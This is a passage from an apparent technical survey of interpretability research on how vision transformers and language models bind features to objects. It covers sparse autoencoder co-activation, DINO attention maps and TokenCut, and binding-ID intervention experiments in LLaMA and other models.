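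Li, Michaud and colleagues also found that latents that occur together tend to point in similar directions. If the same is true of vision networks, how often objects share a scene could also affect affinity, since a fork patch and a plate patch would have more similar vectors than their appearance alone would produce. *Your Self-Supervised Projection Head Captures Object Co-Occurrence Statistics* (2026) found some evidence that vision networks encode which objects tend to occur together. This information was present in several layers and clearest in the projection head, a few extra layers that researchers attach for training and usually discard afterwards.

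Features can also be active together because one is more general than the other. Every dog is an animal, so a network that detects "dog" will normally detect "animal" too. If 100 images out of 1,000 contain an animal and 20 of those contain a dog, the correlation between the two features (phi) is 0.43, well above chance. Both features do apply to the same object here, but the correlation follows from what the words mean and would be the same in a network that could not represent two animals separately.

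DINOv2 seems to have general features of this kind. *Analyzing Hierarchical Structure in Vision Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) looked for latents that respond to a whole family of ImageNet classes under one heading in WordNet, a database that arranges concepts from general to specific. *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) shows a latent that responds to both orcas and grey whales.

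A latent for a class is also active for every member of that class. In one example from *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), suppressing a single car-like latent in DINOv2 removed all the cars and a van from the network's labelling of a street scene. If the latents for "car" and "red" are both active in that scene, we can't tell from them which car is red.

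### Artefacts of the learned list

The causes above concern the network and the images. Other causes come from the sparse autoencoder, whose training rewards low activity.

In the animal and dog example, if the network represents the two features with directions at right angles, each of length 1, the activation for a dog is their sum. An autoencoder with one latent for each feature must activate both at strength 1, for a total activity of 2. A single latent that points diagonally between them can produce the same sum at strength √2, or about 1.41. Total activity is therefore lower if the autoencoder uses the diagonal latent for dogs and keeps the "animal" latent for other animals. Researchers call this absorption, because the specific latent has absorbed part of the general one.

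Absorption can reverse the result of a count. Before absorption, the "animal" latent is on in 100 images, the "dog" latent is on in 20, and both are on in those 20, which gives a phi of 0.43. Afterwards, "animal" is on in only 80 images and "dog" is still on in 20, but they are never on together, and phi drops to −0.04. The network has not changed, and its two features are still always active together on dogs.

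In *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, Dorrell (2026) proves a general version of this. An autoencoder that minimises the standard training objective never contains a latent that turns on only while another is on. He checked about 3,700 latents of an autoencoder trained on GPT2-Small and found no pair that broke the conditions he derived, at least on the kind of text used for training. The method would therefore produce a list of latents without general-and-specific pairs whether or not the network has them.

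Features that always occur together cause a related difficulty. If "wheel" and "bonnet" were always active on the same inputs and in the same proportion, the autoencoder would receive only their sum and could represent both with one latent. The researcher would then have no pair of latents to count, even though the two features co-activate as strongly as possible. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) finds that its training method recovers the true features only when their co-occurrence stays below a certain threshold. But Dorrell shows that two strongly correlated features can keep separate latents if each sometimes varies across its full range while the other is off.

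The opposite error is also possible. *Broken Latents*, a blog post about small artificial examples, describes an autoencoder with eight latents trained on data with four features. The features were independent, and each was active 20% of the time. The autoencoder still learned an extra latent for one combination of two features, because when both are active, the training penalty is smaller for one active latent than for two. So even a dedicated latent for "red square" would not be good evidence that the network had combined red with square.

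One property can also be spread over several latents. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025) found that each latent corresponded to at most one concept, but each concept was distributed across many latents. The five latents in a tight cluster might therefore all represent "red" rather than five different properties of one object.

As expected, co-activation depends on the autoencoder as well as on the network. Clarke and colleagues compared autoencoders with between 768 and 49,152 latents, all trained on the same layer of GPT2-Small, and found that the larger ones produced fewer and smaller clusters. They find this reassuring because it suggests that latents in large autoencoders can mostly be interpreted individually. But the network was the same in every case, so the result also weakens the case for treating the clusters as the network's own representations.

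It is less clear how often these errors occur in practice. Plascencia (2026), in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, trained 200 autoencoders on artificial data made from 256 known features, some of which were active only when a partner was. None recovered all the features, but none merged a pair in the predicted way. The autoencoders reproduced the data almost perfectly, yet most of their latents matched no true feature, and the fraction of latents active was roughly 10 to 28 times what it should have been. The study covers only one basic autoencoder design and one family of artificial data. Still, if latents can be this far from the true features when reconstruction is excellent, good reconstruction does not guarantee that their co-activations mean anything.

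Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *From Flat to Hierarchical*, built an improved autoencoder that picks latents one at a time and subtracts each one's contribution before choosing the next, which lets it keep general and specific features apart. Separate latents for "star" and "coffee" cannot distinguish the company Starbucks from a text that merely mentions both, so *PolySAE* (2026) adds terms for the interaction between latents, which let a combination contribute something that its parts do not. The need for these terms suggests that co-activation alone is not enough, as von der Malsburg and Roelfsema also concluded about the brain.

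### Co-activation at a single patch

Defenders of the co-activation view can answer much of this objection by counting how often features are active together over smaller pieces of the input. Forks and plates often appear in the same photographs, but they mostly occupy different patches. If two features are active at the same patch, a shared scene is a much less likely explanation, and it is more plausible that both describe the same thing. For the same reason, Clarke and colleagues' counts at single tokens are stronger evidence than counts over blocks of 256 tokens.

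The reply works well for the example of the red square and the blue circle. If "red" and "square" are both active at patches on the left, and "blue" and "circle" at patches on the right, swapping the colours changes which features share a patch. Each colour can then be matched to its shape by location, which isn't possible from co-activation alone.

Counting at single patches works less well for the parts of an object, because objects span many patches. Suppose a wheel covers 20 patches and a bonnet 40, and they overlap in 3. Their Jaccard index at the level of patches is 3 / (20 + 40 − 3), or about 0.05. A fork that covers 20 patches and overlaps a 40-patch plate in 3 of them gets the same score. Counting this way removes the false evidence that the fork and plate are one object, but it also removes the evidence that the wheel and bonnet are. To group the wheel and bonnet as parts of one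 car, the network would need some further relation between patches, such as the same-object signal that probes look for.

In deeper layers, attention has already mixed information from other patches into each token, so two features active at the same patch may describe different places in the image. For example, the process that brings "square" to a patch in the middle of the red square could also bring in "circle" from the neighboring shape.

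Even before any such mixing, a patch can contain parts of two objects. The grid doesn't follow the outlines of objects, and a small object has much of its area near an edge. If it is four patches wide and four high, 12 of its 16 patches are on the border. Rawlekar and Gupta (2026), in *Complementing DINO Features with Image Structure for Part Discovery*, examined more than 26,000 patches to study DINO's features at the boundaries between the parts of an object. Patches that straddled a boundary had less distinct features and were harder to assign to one part with confidence. The same probably happens where two objects meet. If the red square touches the blue circle, a patch on the border may have all four features active at once, and the list of active features again doesn't show which colour goes with which shape.

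## The case from attention maps

Attention weights describe how tokens exchange information, whereas co-activation measures describe what each token contains. The argument is that if a network gathers most of its information from the patches inside an object's outline, it must have separated that object from the rest of the image. Like co-activation measures, an attention map needs no labelled outlines, and it consists of numbers that the network computes and uses.

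### The DINO maps

This view owes much to Caron, Touvron and colleagues (2021), who introduced DINO, the predecessor of DINOv2, in *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers*. They found that the CLS token's attention in the last layer often covered the main objects in a photograph, although training had used neither labels nor outlines. They concluded that the network's features explicitly contain a scene's layout, including object boundaries.

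Reading a map off the CLS token takes three steps:

1. Choose an attention head in the last layer, and compute the attention weights from the CLS token's query and every patch's key.
2. Put each weight at its patch's place in the image. An image of 480 by 480 pixels, cut into patches 8 pixels wide, gives a map of 60 by 60 weights.
3. To get a region with a sharp edge, keep the patches with the largest weights until they hold 60% of the total, and discard the rest.

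*Image Segmentation in Foundation Model Era* (2024) describes a variant in which researchers average all the heads' maps before cutting off the low values.

Caron and colleagues compared the regions with the objects marked in photographs from PASCAL VOC 2012. They used the Jaccard index, which is the area that the region and object share divided by the total area they cover. A small DINO transformer scored 45.9%, compared with 27.3% for the same design trained on labels and 22.0% for the same design with random weights. Each score is for the network's best attention head. DINO's lead is large, but its maps follow objects only roughly, since two regions of equal size score 46% when each overlaps about 63% of the other.

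Different heads also attended to different parts of the same image, such as a small flag or partly hidden bushes. This is the closest the maps come to keeping several objects apart, but the evidence is a set of example images.

*Teaching Matters* (2022) repeated the measurement at every layer and for more networks. Three other self-supervised networks, including MAE, produced maps about as good as DINO's. CLIP and a supervised network produced much worse maps in their late layers but came closer in their early and middle layers. Part of the contrast that Caron and colleagues found therefore comes from measuring only the last layer. As with affinity, MAE came much closer to the DINO networks here than it did in Li and colleagues' probe tests.

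### From maps to object discovery

Other researchers soon tried to locate objects automatically with DINO, and the most successful stopped using the CLS token's attention. In *Localizing Objects with Self-Supervised Transformers and no Labels*, Siméoni, Puy and colleagues (2021) compared the last-layer keys of patches with one another. Their method, LOST, starts from the patch that resembles the fewest others, adds similar patches and draws a box around the result. Wang, Shen and colleagues (2022) introduced TokenCut in *Self-Supervised Transformers for Unsupervised Object Discovery using Normalized Cut*. It uses the same keys but treats the patches as nodes in a graph and cuts the graph in two.

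The table gives the percentage of images in which each method's box matched an annotated object. A box matches if the area it shares with the annotation is more than half of their combined area. All three methods used the same small DINO transformer.

| Method | What it reads from DINO | VOC 2007 | VOC 2012 | COCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO-seg | Attention of the CLS token | 45.8 | 46.2 | 42.1 |
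| LOST | Similarity between keys | 61.9 | 64.0 | 50.7 |
| TokenCut | Similarity between keys | 68.8 | 72.1 | 58.8 |

TokenCut works as follows:

1. Compute the cosine similarity between the keys of every pair of patches, which depends on their directions and not their lengths.
2. Connect pairs whose similarity is at least 0.2 with strength 1, and all other pairs with strength 0.00001.
3. Divide the patches into two groups, A and B, so that few connections cross between them relative to the connections each group has.
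4. Decide which group is the foreground, keep its largest unbroken region and draw a box around it.

Step 3 minimises a quantity called the normalized cut:

Ncut(A, B) = C(A, B) / C(A, V) + C(A, B) / C(B, V)

Here V is the set of all patches, and C is the sum of the connection strengths between two sets. Suppose an image has two patches of dog and four of grass. Each patch is connected to itself and to the others of its kind, and one dog patch is also connected to a grass patch it resembles. Separating the dog from the grass breaks one connection and scores 1/5 + 1/17 = 0.26. Separating only the dog patch that doesn't resemble grass also breaks one connection, but scores 1/2 + 1/20 = 0.55. Dividing by each group's connections gives the whole dog the lower, and therefore better, score.

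A real image has too many possible divisions to check, so Wang and colleagues make the problem easier by giving each patch any number instead of a label. They solve (D − E)y = λDy, where E is the table of connection strengths and D lists each patch's total strength along its diagonal. The solution with the smallest λ is useless because it gives every patch the same number. The solution with the next smallest λ gives similar numbers to patches that belong on the same side, and TokenCut splits the patches at the average of these numbers.

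TokenCut takes the group containing the number furthest from zero as the foreground. The numbers must sum to zero when weighted by connection strength. In the example, the dog's connections add up to 5 and the grass's to 17, so if all patches in a group had the same number, the dog's would be 3.4 times as far from zero as the grass's. The rule therefore tends to select the less connected group, which is usually the smaller one. In a close-up where the dog fills most of the frame, it would probably pick the grass. LOST similarly assumes that an object covers less area than the background.

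Much of the separation between individual objects also comes from the procedure. Two similar dogs standing apart would probably end up in the same group, and only the search for an unbroken region in step 4 would separate them. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that TokenCut misses one of the objects when several overlap and that it cannot handle occlusion.

TokenCut's success is also weaker evidence about attention than it may seem, because TokenCut compares keys with keys, while an attention head compares queries with keys. Wang and colleagues originally wrote that their method used the attention scores of all the patches, but the journal version, *TokenCut* (2022), calls the connections similarity scores. The results show, much as affinity does, that patches of a foreground object have similar keys, but not that the network directs its attention by object.

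### Spurious regions in the CLS map

CLS maps often highlight regions that contain no object. In *Finding Distributed Object-Centric Properties in Self-Supervised Transformers*, Rawlekar, Swain and colleagues (2026) attribute this to DINO's training, which trains the CLS token to summarise the whole image. Background and texture can help with a summary, so the token also gathers information from them. Rawlekar and colleagues argue that information about objects is in the relations between patches, and that summarising the image dilutes it.

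Their remedy, Object-DINO, compares patches with one another instead of using the CLS token. For every head in every layer, it computes the similarities between the patches' queries, between their keys and between their values, then averages the three sets. It sorts the heads into five clusters by the resulting patterns and keeps the cluster with the most heads from the last layer. On 4,000 COCO photographs, this cluster regularly included heads from layers 8 to 10 and usually excluded 4 of the last layer's 12 heads.

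Using the selected heads raised TokenCut's success rate on VOC 2007 from 16.2% to 25.7% with DINOv2 and from 26.0% to 30.8% with DINOv3. Using only the selected heads from DINOv3's last layer gave 27.5%, so most of the gain came from earlier layers. This supports the claim that information about objects is spread across layers. The paper's finding that the last layer has the most object-related heads is less informative, because the method selects its cluster by counting heads in that layer.

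Training on whole images is unlikely to be the full explanation for the noise. *Two Global Crops Suffice* (2026) explains that only the original DINO trains just the CLS token. DINOv2 also trains the student network to match the teacher's features at individual patches hidden from the student. TokenCut scored 16.2% with DINOv2, compared with the 68.8% that Wang and colleagues reported with the original DINO, although one would expect the patch training to make relations between patches more informative. The two studies used different networks and may have differed in other settings, but the gap is very large. *Teaching Matters* also found that averaging the attention maps of all the patch tokens gave regions about as accurate as the CLS token's, so the CLS token may not be unusually noisy.

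DINOv2 scored low on object discovery, but DINOv2 networks gave Li and colleagues their best probe results. A low object discovery score therefore may not mean that a network lacks information about objects.

Rawlekar and colleagues say their method separates foreground from background but does not accurately separate one object from another. When they gave its maps to vision-language models, the models made fewer mistakes about which objects were present. LLaVA-1.5's score on one test rose from 79.2 to 82.7. Other models can evidently use the information in the maps, but this is not evidence that DINO itself uses it.

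### Background patches with high attention

Some of the spurious regions have a more specific cause. In *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (2023), Darcet and colleagues examined isolated bright spots in attention maps, often on plain background such as sky. They found these artefacts in both supervised and self-supervised transformers, according to *Know Your Attention Maps* (2025). They proposed that the network reuses the tokens of uninformative patches for internal computations. Describing a patch of sky takes little space, so its token can hold other information, which the rest of the network then collects through attention.

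Their solution was to add extra tokens, called registers, that don't correspond to any patch. *Unlocking Generalization in Polyp Segmentation with DINO Self-Attention "keys"* (2025) describes a version with four registers. Networks trained with registers no longer repurpose background patches, and their attention maps are cleaner.

Supporters of attention maps can therefore treat the bright spots as a fault that better design removes. But if a token can receive attention because of what the network has stored in it, a high weight does not establish that the network is responding to what the patch shows. Nobody would notice the difference on an object, where bright regions look sensible.

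Longer training also made patch tokens more similar to the CLS token, and they lost information about their own part of the image. DINOv3 adds a training term to prevent this. The term compares the student's Gram matrix, a table of the dot products between all pairs of patches, with that of an earlier version of the teacher, whose patch tokens were still more informative. The pattern of similarity between patches first arose without labels, but its strength in the finished network comes partly from the designers' choice to preserve it, and not only from learning to match views of an image.

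### Grouping by likeness

Attention may also follow objects only because patches of the same object tend to look alike, as Mehrani and Tsotsos argued in *Self-attention in Vision Transformers Performs Perceptual Grouping, Not Attention* (2023). They expected attention to group similar patches because the dot product between a query and a key is a kind of similarity score. In their tests, attention grouped figures by features such as colour. It generally did not favour an item that differed from all the others in a display, although people notice such an item at once. Li and colleagues cite the work as evidence that self-attention groups patches by low-level similarity and does not reliably bind them into objects.

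The criticism is weaker than it first appears. Queries and keys come from separate learned matrices, so a head can give high scores to patches that look different if training has matched the query of one to the key of the other. In deeper layers, "similar" can also mean similar in class or position. A head may therefore have learned to use similarity of colour, but the formula for attention doesn't require it. The objection still applies to most of the maps described so far, because a brown dog on green grass would produce a dog-shaped region whether attention followed dogs or brown things. To decide between these explanations, researchers need images in which parts of the same object look different or separate objects look alike.

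### Whether attention explains the output

An attention map could follow an object perfectly and still reveal little about what the network does with it. Researchers debated this problem in language models before vision models. In *Attention is not Explanation* (2019), Jain and Wallace studied text classifiers that used attention to weight the words of a document. The weights often correlated poorly with other measures of how much each word mattered. For many documents, they could also substitute very different weights and get nearly the same prediction.

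If two patches of sky have identical value vectors, moving all the attention weight from one to the other changes the map but not the weighted sum that a token receives. The lengths of the value vectors also matter. A patch with a weight of 0.6 and a value vector of length 0.1 contributes a vector of length 0.06, while a patch with a weight of 0.4 and a value vector of length 2 contributes one of length 0.8. The map would show the first patch as brighter, although the second contributes over ten times as much.

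Wiegreffe and Pinter replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019) that Jain and Wallace had chosen their substitute weights separately for each document, and so had not shown that a trained network would ever produce them. Wiegreffe and Pinter instead trained entire networks to give similar predictions with different attention. They then gave each set of weights to a simpler model as a fixed guide to which words mattered, and the original weights were more useful than the substitutes. They also pointed out that an explanation can be informative without being the only possible one.

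Wiegreffe and Pinter's results suggest that learned attention weights are not arbitrary, so an attention map that follows an object is worth investigating. But they do not establish that the network's output depends on the map having that shape. The classifiers they tested also had a single attention step, whereas a vision transformer has many layers with several heads each, so any one map is further removed from the output.

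### Comparing attention with the same-object signal

Li and colleagues tested more directly whether attention follows objects. They correlated the probe's IsSameObject scores at one layer with the attention weights between the same patches at the next layer. They appear to have used the simple image with two identical cars and a boat. Early layers showed almost no correlation. In two middle layers, the correlations were 0.163 and 0.201, which are statistically significant but account for only about 3% and 4% of the variation. In deeper layers, some pairs of patches had high attention despite low IsSameObject scores. Li and colleagues suggest that these may be background patches that the network reuses for internal computation.

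They conclude that the network uses the same-object signal to allocate attention, and that the correlation is modest because attention has many other purposes. The first claim goes beyond the evidence. Nearby patches tend to belong to the same object and may also attend to each other for unrelated reasons, which would produce a correlation even if no head used the signal.

The low figures do not show that attention ignores objects either. Suppose an image has 1,000 patches, 250 of which belong to the same object as a given patch, and that patch divides all its attention equally among 10 of the 250. All of its attention stays inside the object, but the correlation between its attention weights and perfect same-object scores is only 0.17, because the other 240 patches of the object receive no attention. Selective attention therefore lowers a correlation computed over all pairs.

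Li and colleagues also built a probe from the next layer's query and key matrices. They kept these matrices fixed and trained only a constant that sets the score needed for the answer "same object". If attention scores already separated same-object pairs from the others, this probe should have done well. It did worse than the trained quadratic probe, and they conclude that the trained probe captures something beyond attention.

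Two details make this comparison hard to interpret. The published formula puts a minus sign in front of the attention score, so a higher score makes "same object" less likely. This may be a misprint, but if the experiment used the formula as written, the probe had little chance of succeeding. The formula also appears to use the layer's full query and key matrices, which would sum the scores of all its heads. If only one head tracked objects closely, the other heads' scores could obscure its signal. Testing each head separately would avoid this.

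### Heads that follow an outline

In *I Walk the Line*, Tartaglini and Lepori (2026) examined individual heads using images designed to separate an outline from the similarity of its parts. They started from the Gestalt principle of continuity, that people tend to see elements forming a continuous curve as parts of one object. They looked for heads that respond to such curves in seven vision transformers, including versions of DINO, MAE, CLIP and supervised networks.

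Each image showed a smooth, randomly shaped blob of one colour on a background of another. The test had four steps:

1. Choose a patch on the edge of the blob, and slide it step by step through the position where its piece of the outline lines up with the pieces in neighbouring patches.
2. At each step, record the highest attention weight that any of those neighbours gives to the patch.
3. Repeat the measurement with the patch rotated by 90 or 270 degrees, so that it has the same pixels but its piece of the outline no longer joins up.
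4. Divide the first weight by the second, and replace any result below 1 with 1.

The continuity sensitivity index is the attention weight from a neighbouring patch to a given patch when the outline joins up, divided by the weight when the given patch is rotated. If these weights are 0.16 and 0.02, the index is 8. A head that responded only to colour would score about 1, because the patch contains the same pixels in both cases.

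Rotating the patch changes the direction of the edge inside it, so a head that only matched edges of similar direction would also score above 1. Sliding the patch helps to exclude this explanation because it leaves the direction unchanged. For the heads with the highest scores, the index peaked where the outline lined up and fell steadily as the patch moved away, which suggests that these heads respond to the alignment itself.

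Tartaglini and Lepori found such heads in all the trained networks, mostly in the first four layers. Two untrained networks scored 1 everywhere except in the first layer, where the input is still close to raw pixels. Heads that scored highly on the blobs also tended to score highly on other images. The researchers compared the scores of each network's 144 heads on the blobs, on open curves and on photographed objects from ImageNet, and found an average correlation of 0.664 between two sets of images.

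This is better evidence than a map that merely looks like an object, because the control rules out similar colour as the explanation. But it shows a narrower ability than representing whole objects. Linking neighbouring patches along a boundary doesn't connect them to the inside of the object, and a head that follows continuous edges would presumably also follow the edge of a shadow or a line painted on a road. The index is also a ratio, so it can be high even when both attention weights are tiny.

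Tartaglini and Lepori tested whether the heads contribute to binding by disabling them. They had trained a same-object probe on images of two identical blobs, and they scored it on both intact images and scrambled versions with broken outlines. For each probed layer, they took the five heads in earlier layers with the highest continuity scores and replaced each head's output with its average. If these heads help the network group patches by continuity, the probe should lose more accuracy on intact images than on scrambled ones.

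It did in at least one layer of every network. For comparison, the researchers disabled 20 random sets of heads, each with the same number of heads from each layer. In at least one layer per network, disabling the continuity heads typically had a more selective effect than disabling the random sets. This standard is lenient, because one of 12 layers may stand out by chance. But many networks had more than five heads that seemed to follow continuity, so some of the random sets probably included a few, which would make the difference look smaller than it is. Tartaglini and Lepori call the results positive but "somewhat preliminary".

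Disabling heads is an intervention, so this experiment goes further than reading a map or correlating it with a probe. But it measured only the probe's accuracy. The result suggests that continuity heads help produce the signal the probe reads, but it does not show whether the network's output depends on that signal.

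## The case that only changing the representation can prove it

Some researchers think a signal counts as binding only if the network's output depends on it. In their view, a successful probe shows that a layer contains certain information, while an intervention can show that the network uses that information for binding.

One intervention, ablation, removes or scrambles part of an activation. If the output gets worse, that part mattered for something, though not necessarily for binding. A swap is a more specific test. Suppose a network marks "red" and "square" with one tag and "blue" and "circle" with another. If researchers exchange the tags on the two colours, the network should call the square blue and the circle red. General damage would rarely produce exactly those two errors.

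This test needs a network whose output shows which attribute goes with which object. Language models can produce such output, so researchers first used the method on them.

### Two people and two countries

In *How Do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, Feng and Steinhardt (2023) gave models short texts that place two people in the capitals of two countries. For example, Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob lives in the capital of Thailand, and the model has to name Bob's city. They call the people entities and the countries attributes. Swapping the countries leaves the list of names and countries unchanged, just as swapping the colours of the red square and the blue circle leaves the list of colours and shapes unchanged. Each text also uses new pairs, so the model cannot have memorised them in training.

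Most of the experiments used LLaMA-30b, a language model with about 30 billion adjustable numbers. In such a model, each token can draw only on the tokens before it. By the time the model reaches the question, whatever it can use from the text is in the activations of the text's tokens. Feng and Steinhardt changed those activations as follows:

1. Run the model on the text about Alice and Bob, and store the activations.
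2. Run it on a second text with other people and countries, such as Carol in Italy and Dave in Japan.
3. Replace the activations of "France", at every layer, with those of "Italy", and keep the rest of the first text's activations as they were.
4. Ask where each person lives.

They predicted that the model would now place Alice in Rome and leave Bob in Bangkok. They use the term factorizability to mean that each token's activations hold its own content and a tag, but not the identity of its partner. The results matched their prediction. When they replaced both the first person and the first country, the model answered correctly for the new person. When asked about the old one, it gave roughly equal probabilities to all the countries' capitals.

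If the activations of "Italy" had encoded that Italy was Carol's country, the model should not have linked them to Alice. The two main remaining explanations are that the name and the country carry matching tags, or that the model uses positions in the text to pair the first person named with the first country named.

To separate these explanations, Feng and Steinhardt tested position independence. The models they studied apply position information at every layer, when computing attention scores, so researchers can change a token's apparent position without changing its activation. Feng and Steinhardt gradually shifted the apparent positions of the two names until they had swapped. If the pairing depended on apparent position, the answers should have reversed, but they hardly changed. Moving the countries had a small effect, because the model favoured whichever country appeared later, no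 matter whom the question was about. Feng and Steinhardt treat this as a general bias and correct for it when they calculate accuracy.

### Adding and subtracting tags

Feng and Steinhardt call the tag a binding ID and propose that the model adds it to the content as a vector. For a country c in the k-th pair, the activation would be:

Z = f(c) + b(k)

Here f(c) represents the country and b(k) is the tag for the k-th pair. Names follow the same pattern, with their own content and tag vectors.

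Nobody can observe b(k) on its own, but the difference between two values of it is easy to estimate. Feng and Steinhardt subtracted the activations of countries in first place from those of countries in second place and averaged the results over 500 samples. Information specific to each country averages out, leaving Δ = b(2) − b(1). Adding Δ to "France" and subtracting it from "Thailand" should exchange their tags, so that the model places Alice in Bangkok and Bob in Paris.

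The table gives the share of questions the model answered according to the original text. Each cell shows the result for the first person and then the second. The last column uses vectors of the same length as Δ but in random directions.

| Tags exchanged | With difference vectors | With random vectors |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 / 1.00 | |
| Those of the countries | 0.00 / 0.03 | 0.98 / 1.00 |
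| Those of the names | 0.00 / 0.01 | 0.98 / 1.00 |
| Both | 0.97 / 0.99 | 0.97 / 1.00 |

Accuracy here compares only the two countries in the text, so a confused model would score about 0.5. A score near 0 means the model almost always gave the other person's city. When both sets of tags are exchanged, accuracy recovers because each name matches its original country again. Damage would be very unlikely to produce this recovery, since exchanging both sets changes more of the activations than exchanging one.

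The recovery after the double exchange is better evidence than the comparison with random vectors, which are a weaker control than they seem. An activation in this model has thousands of entries, so a random direction is nearly at right angles to almost any direction the network uses. Many meaningful vectors with no role in binding would therefore also have had more effect than a random one.

Editing the pairs also changed answers that required several steps of reasoning. In a harder task for a larger model, LLaMA-65b, the question stated which colour the resident of each city liked, and the model had to get from a person to a country, a city and finally a colour. It was right 73% of the time about the first person and 79% about the second. After Feng and Steinhardt swapped the countries' tags, those figures fell to 25% and 28%. The model now gave the other person's colour about as often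 as it had given the right one before the swap, so it was evidently using the swapped pairs to work out its answers.

Tags from one task also worked in another. In texts about three people, Feng and Steinhardt removed the differences between the tags, which reduced accuracy to 30%, about chance. Adding the differences back raised it to 88%. Differences taken from texts about coloured shapes raised it to 71%, while random ones left it at 31%. The model therefore seems to mark pairs in a fairly general way, for people and countries as well as for colours and shapes.

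Language models do not always use matching tags. In a multiple-choice task, a different model had to remember which letter stood for "positive" and which for "negative". Feng and Steinhardt copied the activations from the end of each option's text, where the tokens were the same in both versions of the list. This was almost enough to make the model swap the letters, so those activations must have carried the option together with its letter. They call this direct binding, and a researcher who looked only for matching tags would have missed it.

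### From tags to whole statements

Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024) built on this work in *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*. An ordinary probe might find "Greg", "Laura", "nurse" and "physicist" in a text without finding out who does which job. A propositional probe recovers the complete statements in two stages:

1. Feature probes read each token's activation and identify names, jobs and other properties.
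2. A comparison within a "binding subspace", a small set of directions in which tokens that belong together have similar activations, matches each name with its properties.

If "Greg" is more similar to "nurse" than to "physicist" in this subspace, the output is that Greg works as a nurse. The second stage resembles the quadratic probe for IsSameObject, since both compute a score from products of two activations. But the researchers found the binding subspace by looking for directions that affect how the model pairs things, whereas Li and colleagues trained their probe on labelled pairs of patches.

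The probes, trained on simple template sentences, still worked on short stories and Spanish translations. They also recovered the correct statements in some cases where the model's answer contradicted the text, for example because of a hidden malicious instruction or a gender stereotype about jobs.

Those cases complicate the demand for interventions. If a network holds the right pairs but uses other information to answer, changing the pairs may not change the answer. This would not show that the pairs were absent. An intervention tests whether a network uses a representation on a particular task, so a null result provides little evidence about other tasks.

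### What the tag records

The experiments with difference vectors show that something like a tag exists, but not what it records. Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2024) argue in *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models* that the tag is mainly an order index, which marks a pair as the first, second or third in the text.

Dai and colleagues gave Llama2-7B texts that list seven objects in seven boxes, then asked it what one box contained. In the model's middle layers, they found a direction along which the activations of the boxes lined up in the order the text had mentioned them. They then moved the activation of the first box along this direction in equal steps. In one text, the first box, Box Z, contained coffee, and the later boxes contained a stone, a map, a coat, a string, a watch and meat. After one step the model answered that Box Z contained the stone, after two or three steps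 the map, and after four the string. It never answered with the coat. They suggest that these repeats and gaps occur because each place in the order occupies a range along the direction, so a fixed step sometimes stays within a range and sometimes jumps over one.

Feng and Steinhardt also found that tags vary continuously. When they gave two pairs nearly identical tags, the model confused the pairs, but it distinguished them when the tags were far enough apart, even with combinations of tags that the researchers had made up.

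An order index is compatible with position independence. Feng and Steinhardt changed the names' apparent positions after the model had computed their activations. Those activations could already have encoded "first" or "second", and changing the positions would not erase that. Order also differs from token position. Dai and colleagues prepared texts that begin with filler words such as "I will find out that", which shift the token position of every box but leave the order of the boxes unchanged.

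Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, tested the tags more strictly by training small networks from scratch. Each input was two pairs and a query, as in "Alice friendly Bob tall Bob", where the answer is "tall", though the experiments used arbitrary tokens instead of words. Li and Webb estimated an ID vector for each position by averaging the query's activations, first over inputs where the query repeated the first entity and then over inputs where it repeated the second. At test time they subtracted one vector from the query's activation and added the other.

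The vectors were estimated on half of the entities and tested on the other half, so they could not work by carrying information about the particular entities in the test. The exchange made the network give the other entity's attribute in 100% of trials, both in a transformer and in a multilayer perceptron, a simpler kind of network without attention.

Li and Webb also compared inputs that contained the same pairs in opposite orders, which left the right answer unchanged. They copied the outputs of single attention heads from one version to the other and found two heads in the first layer that passed on whether the queried pair came first or second. So the tag in these small transformers is also a position in a list.

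A network could succeed at the task without a tag of this kind. When training used each token either only as an entity or only as an attribute, exchanging the ID vectors changed the answer in just 44% of trials. In a related task, networks had to continue a pattern such as ABA or ABB with new tokens. Some were almost always right on data like their training data, yet the equivalent exchange had almost no effect, because these networks had learned which tokens usually filled which role. Accuracy alone could not have distinguished them from networks that used abstract roles, which is a good argument for interventions.

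In longer texts, language models seem to rely only partly on an order index. *Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) reported that models become unreliable at finding pairs by order in long lists, especially in the middle. The models then also rely on the content of the pair, or on a pointer directly to the answer.

To tell these mechanisms apart, the researchers used pairs of texts for which each mechanism predicts a different answer. Suppose the first text states that Ann loves pie, Bob loves jam and Carl loves figs, in that order. In the second, Carl loves figs, Bob loves pie and Ann loves jam. The question both times is who loves jam. The researcher copies an activation from the end of the second question into the first:

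- If it carries "the third pair", the model should answer Carl, who comes third in the first text.
- If it carries "jam", the model should answer Bob, who loves jam in the first text.
- If it carries a pointer to the answer itself, the model should say Ann.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues call these the positional, lexical and reflexive mechanisms. They found that models mix all three, so an experiment with only two pairs may show a much simpler system than the one a model uses on a long text.

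### Places in an image

Researchers can run similar tests on images using vision-language models. In these models, a vision transformer converts the image into tokens, which a language model processes together with the words. *Visual symbolic mechanisms* (Assouel, Campbell and Webb, 2025) studied one such model, Qwen2-VL-7B, using images of coloured shapes on a grid. Each image came with a caption that described all but one of the shapes, and the model had to describe the remaining one.

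At the final word of the unfinished caption, the activations first distinguished the missing object's location, most clearly around layer 19, and then its colour and shape a few layers later. Assouel and colleagues suggest that the model finds the object's location and then uses it as an index, which they call a position ID, to fetch the object's features.

They tested this by copying the outputs of attention heads at the final word from one image to another. Suppose the original image has object A on the left and object B on the right, and the caption has already described A. In a second image, A and B are swapped. B is still to be described in both images, but in the second it is on the left. A head that passes on B's colour should have the same output in both, so copying its output from the second image to the original should change nothing. If the head passes on location instead, the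 copied output will be "left", where the original image has A, so the model should describe A again.

To find heads that pass on features, they used a second image in which a new object, C, replaced B in the same place. Because the location is the same, a head that passes on location makes no difference, while a head that passes on features should make the model give C's colour.

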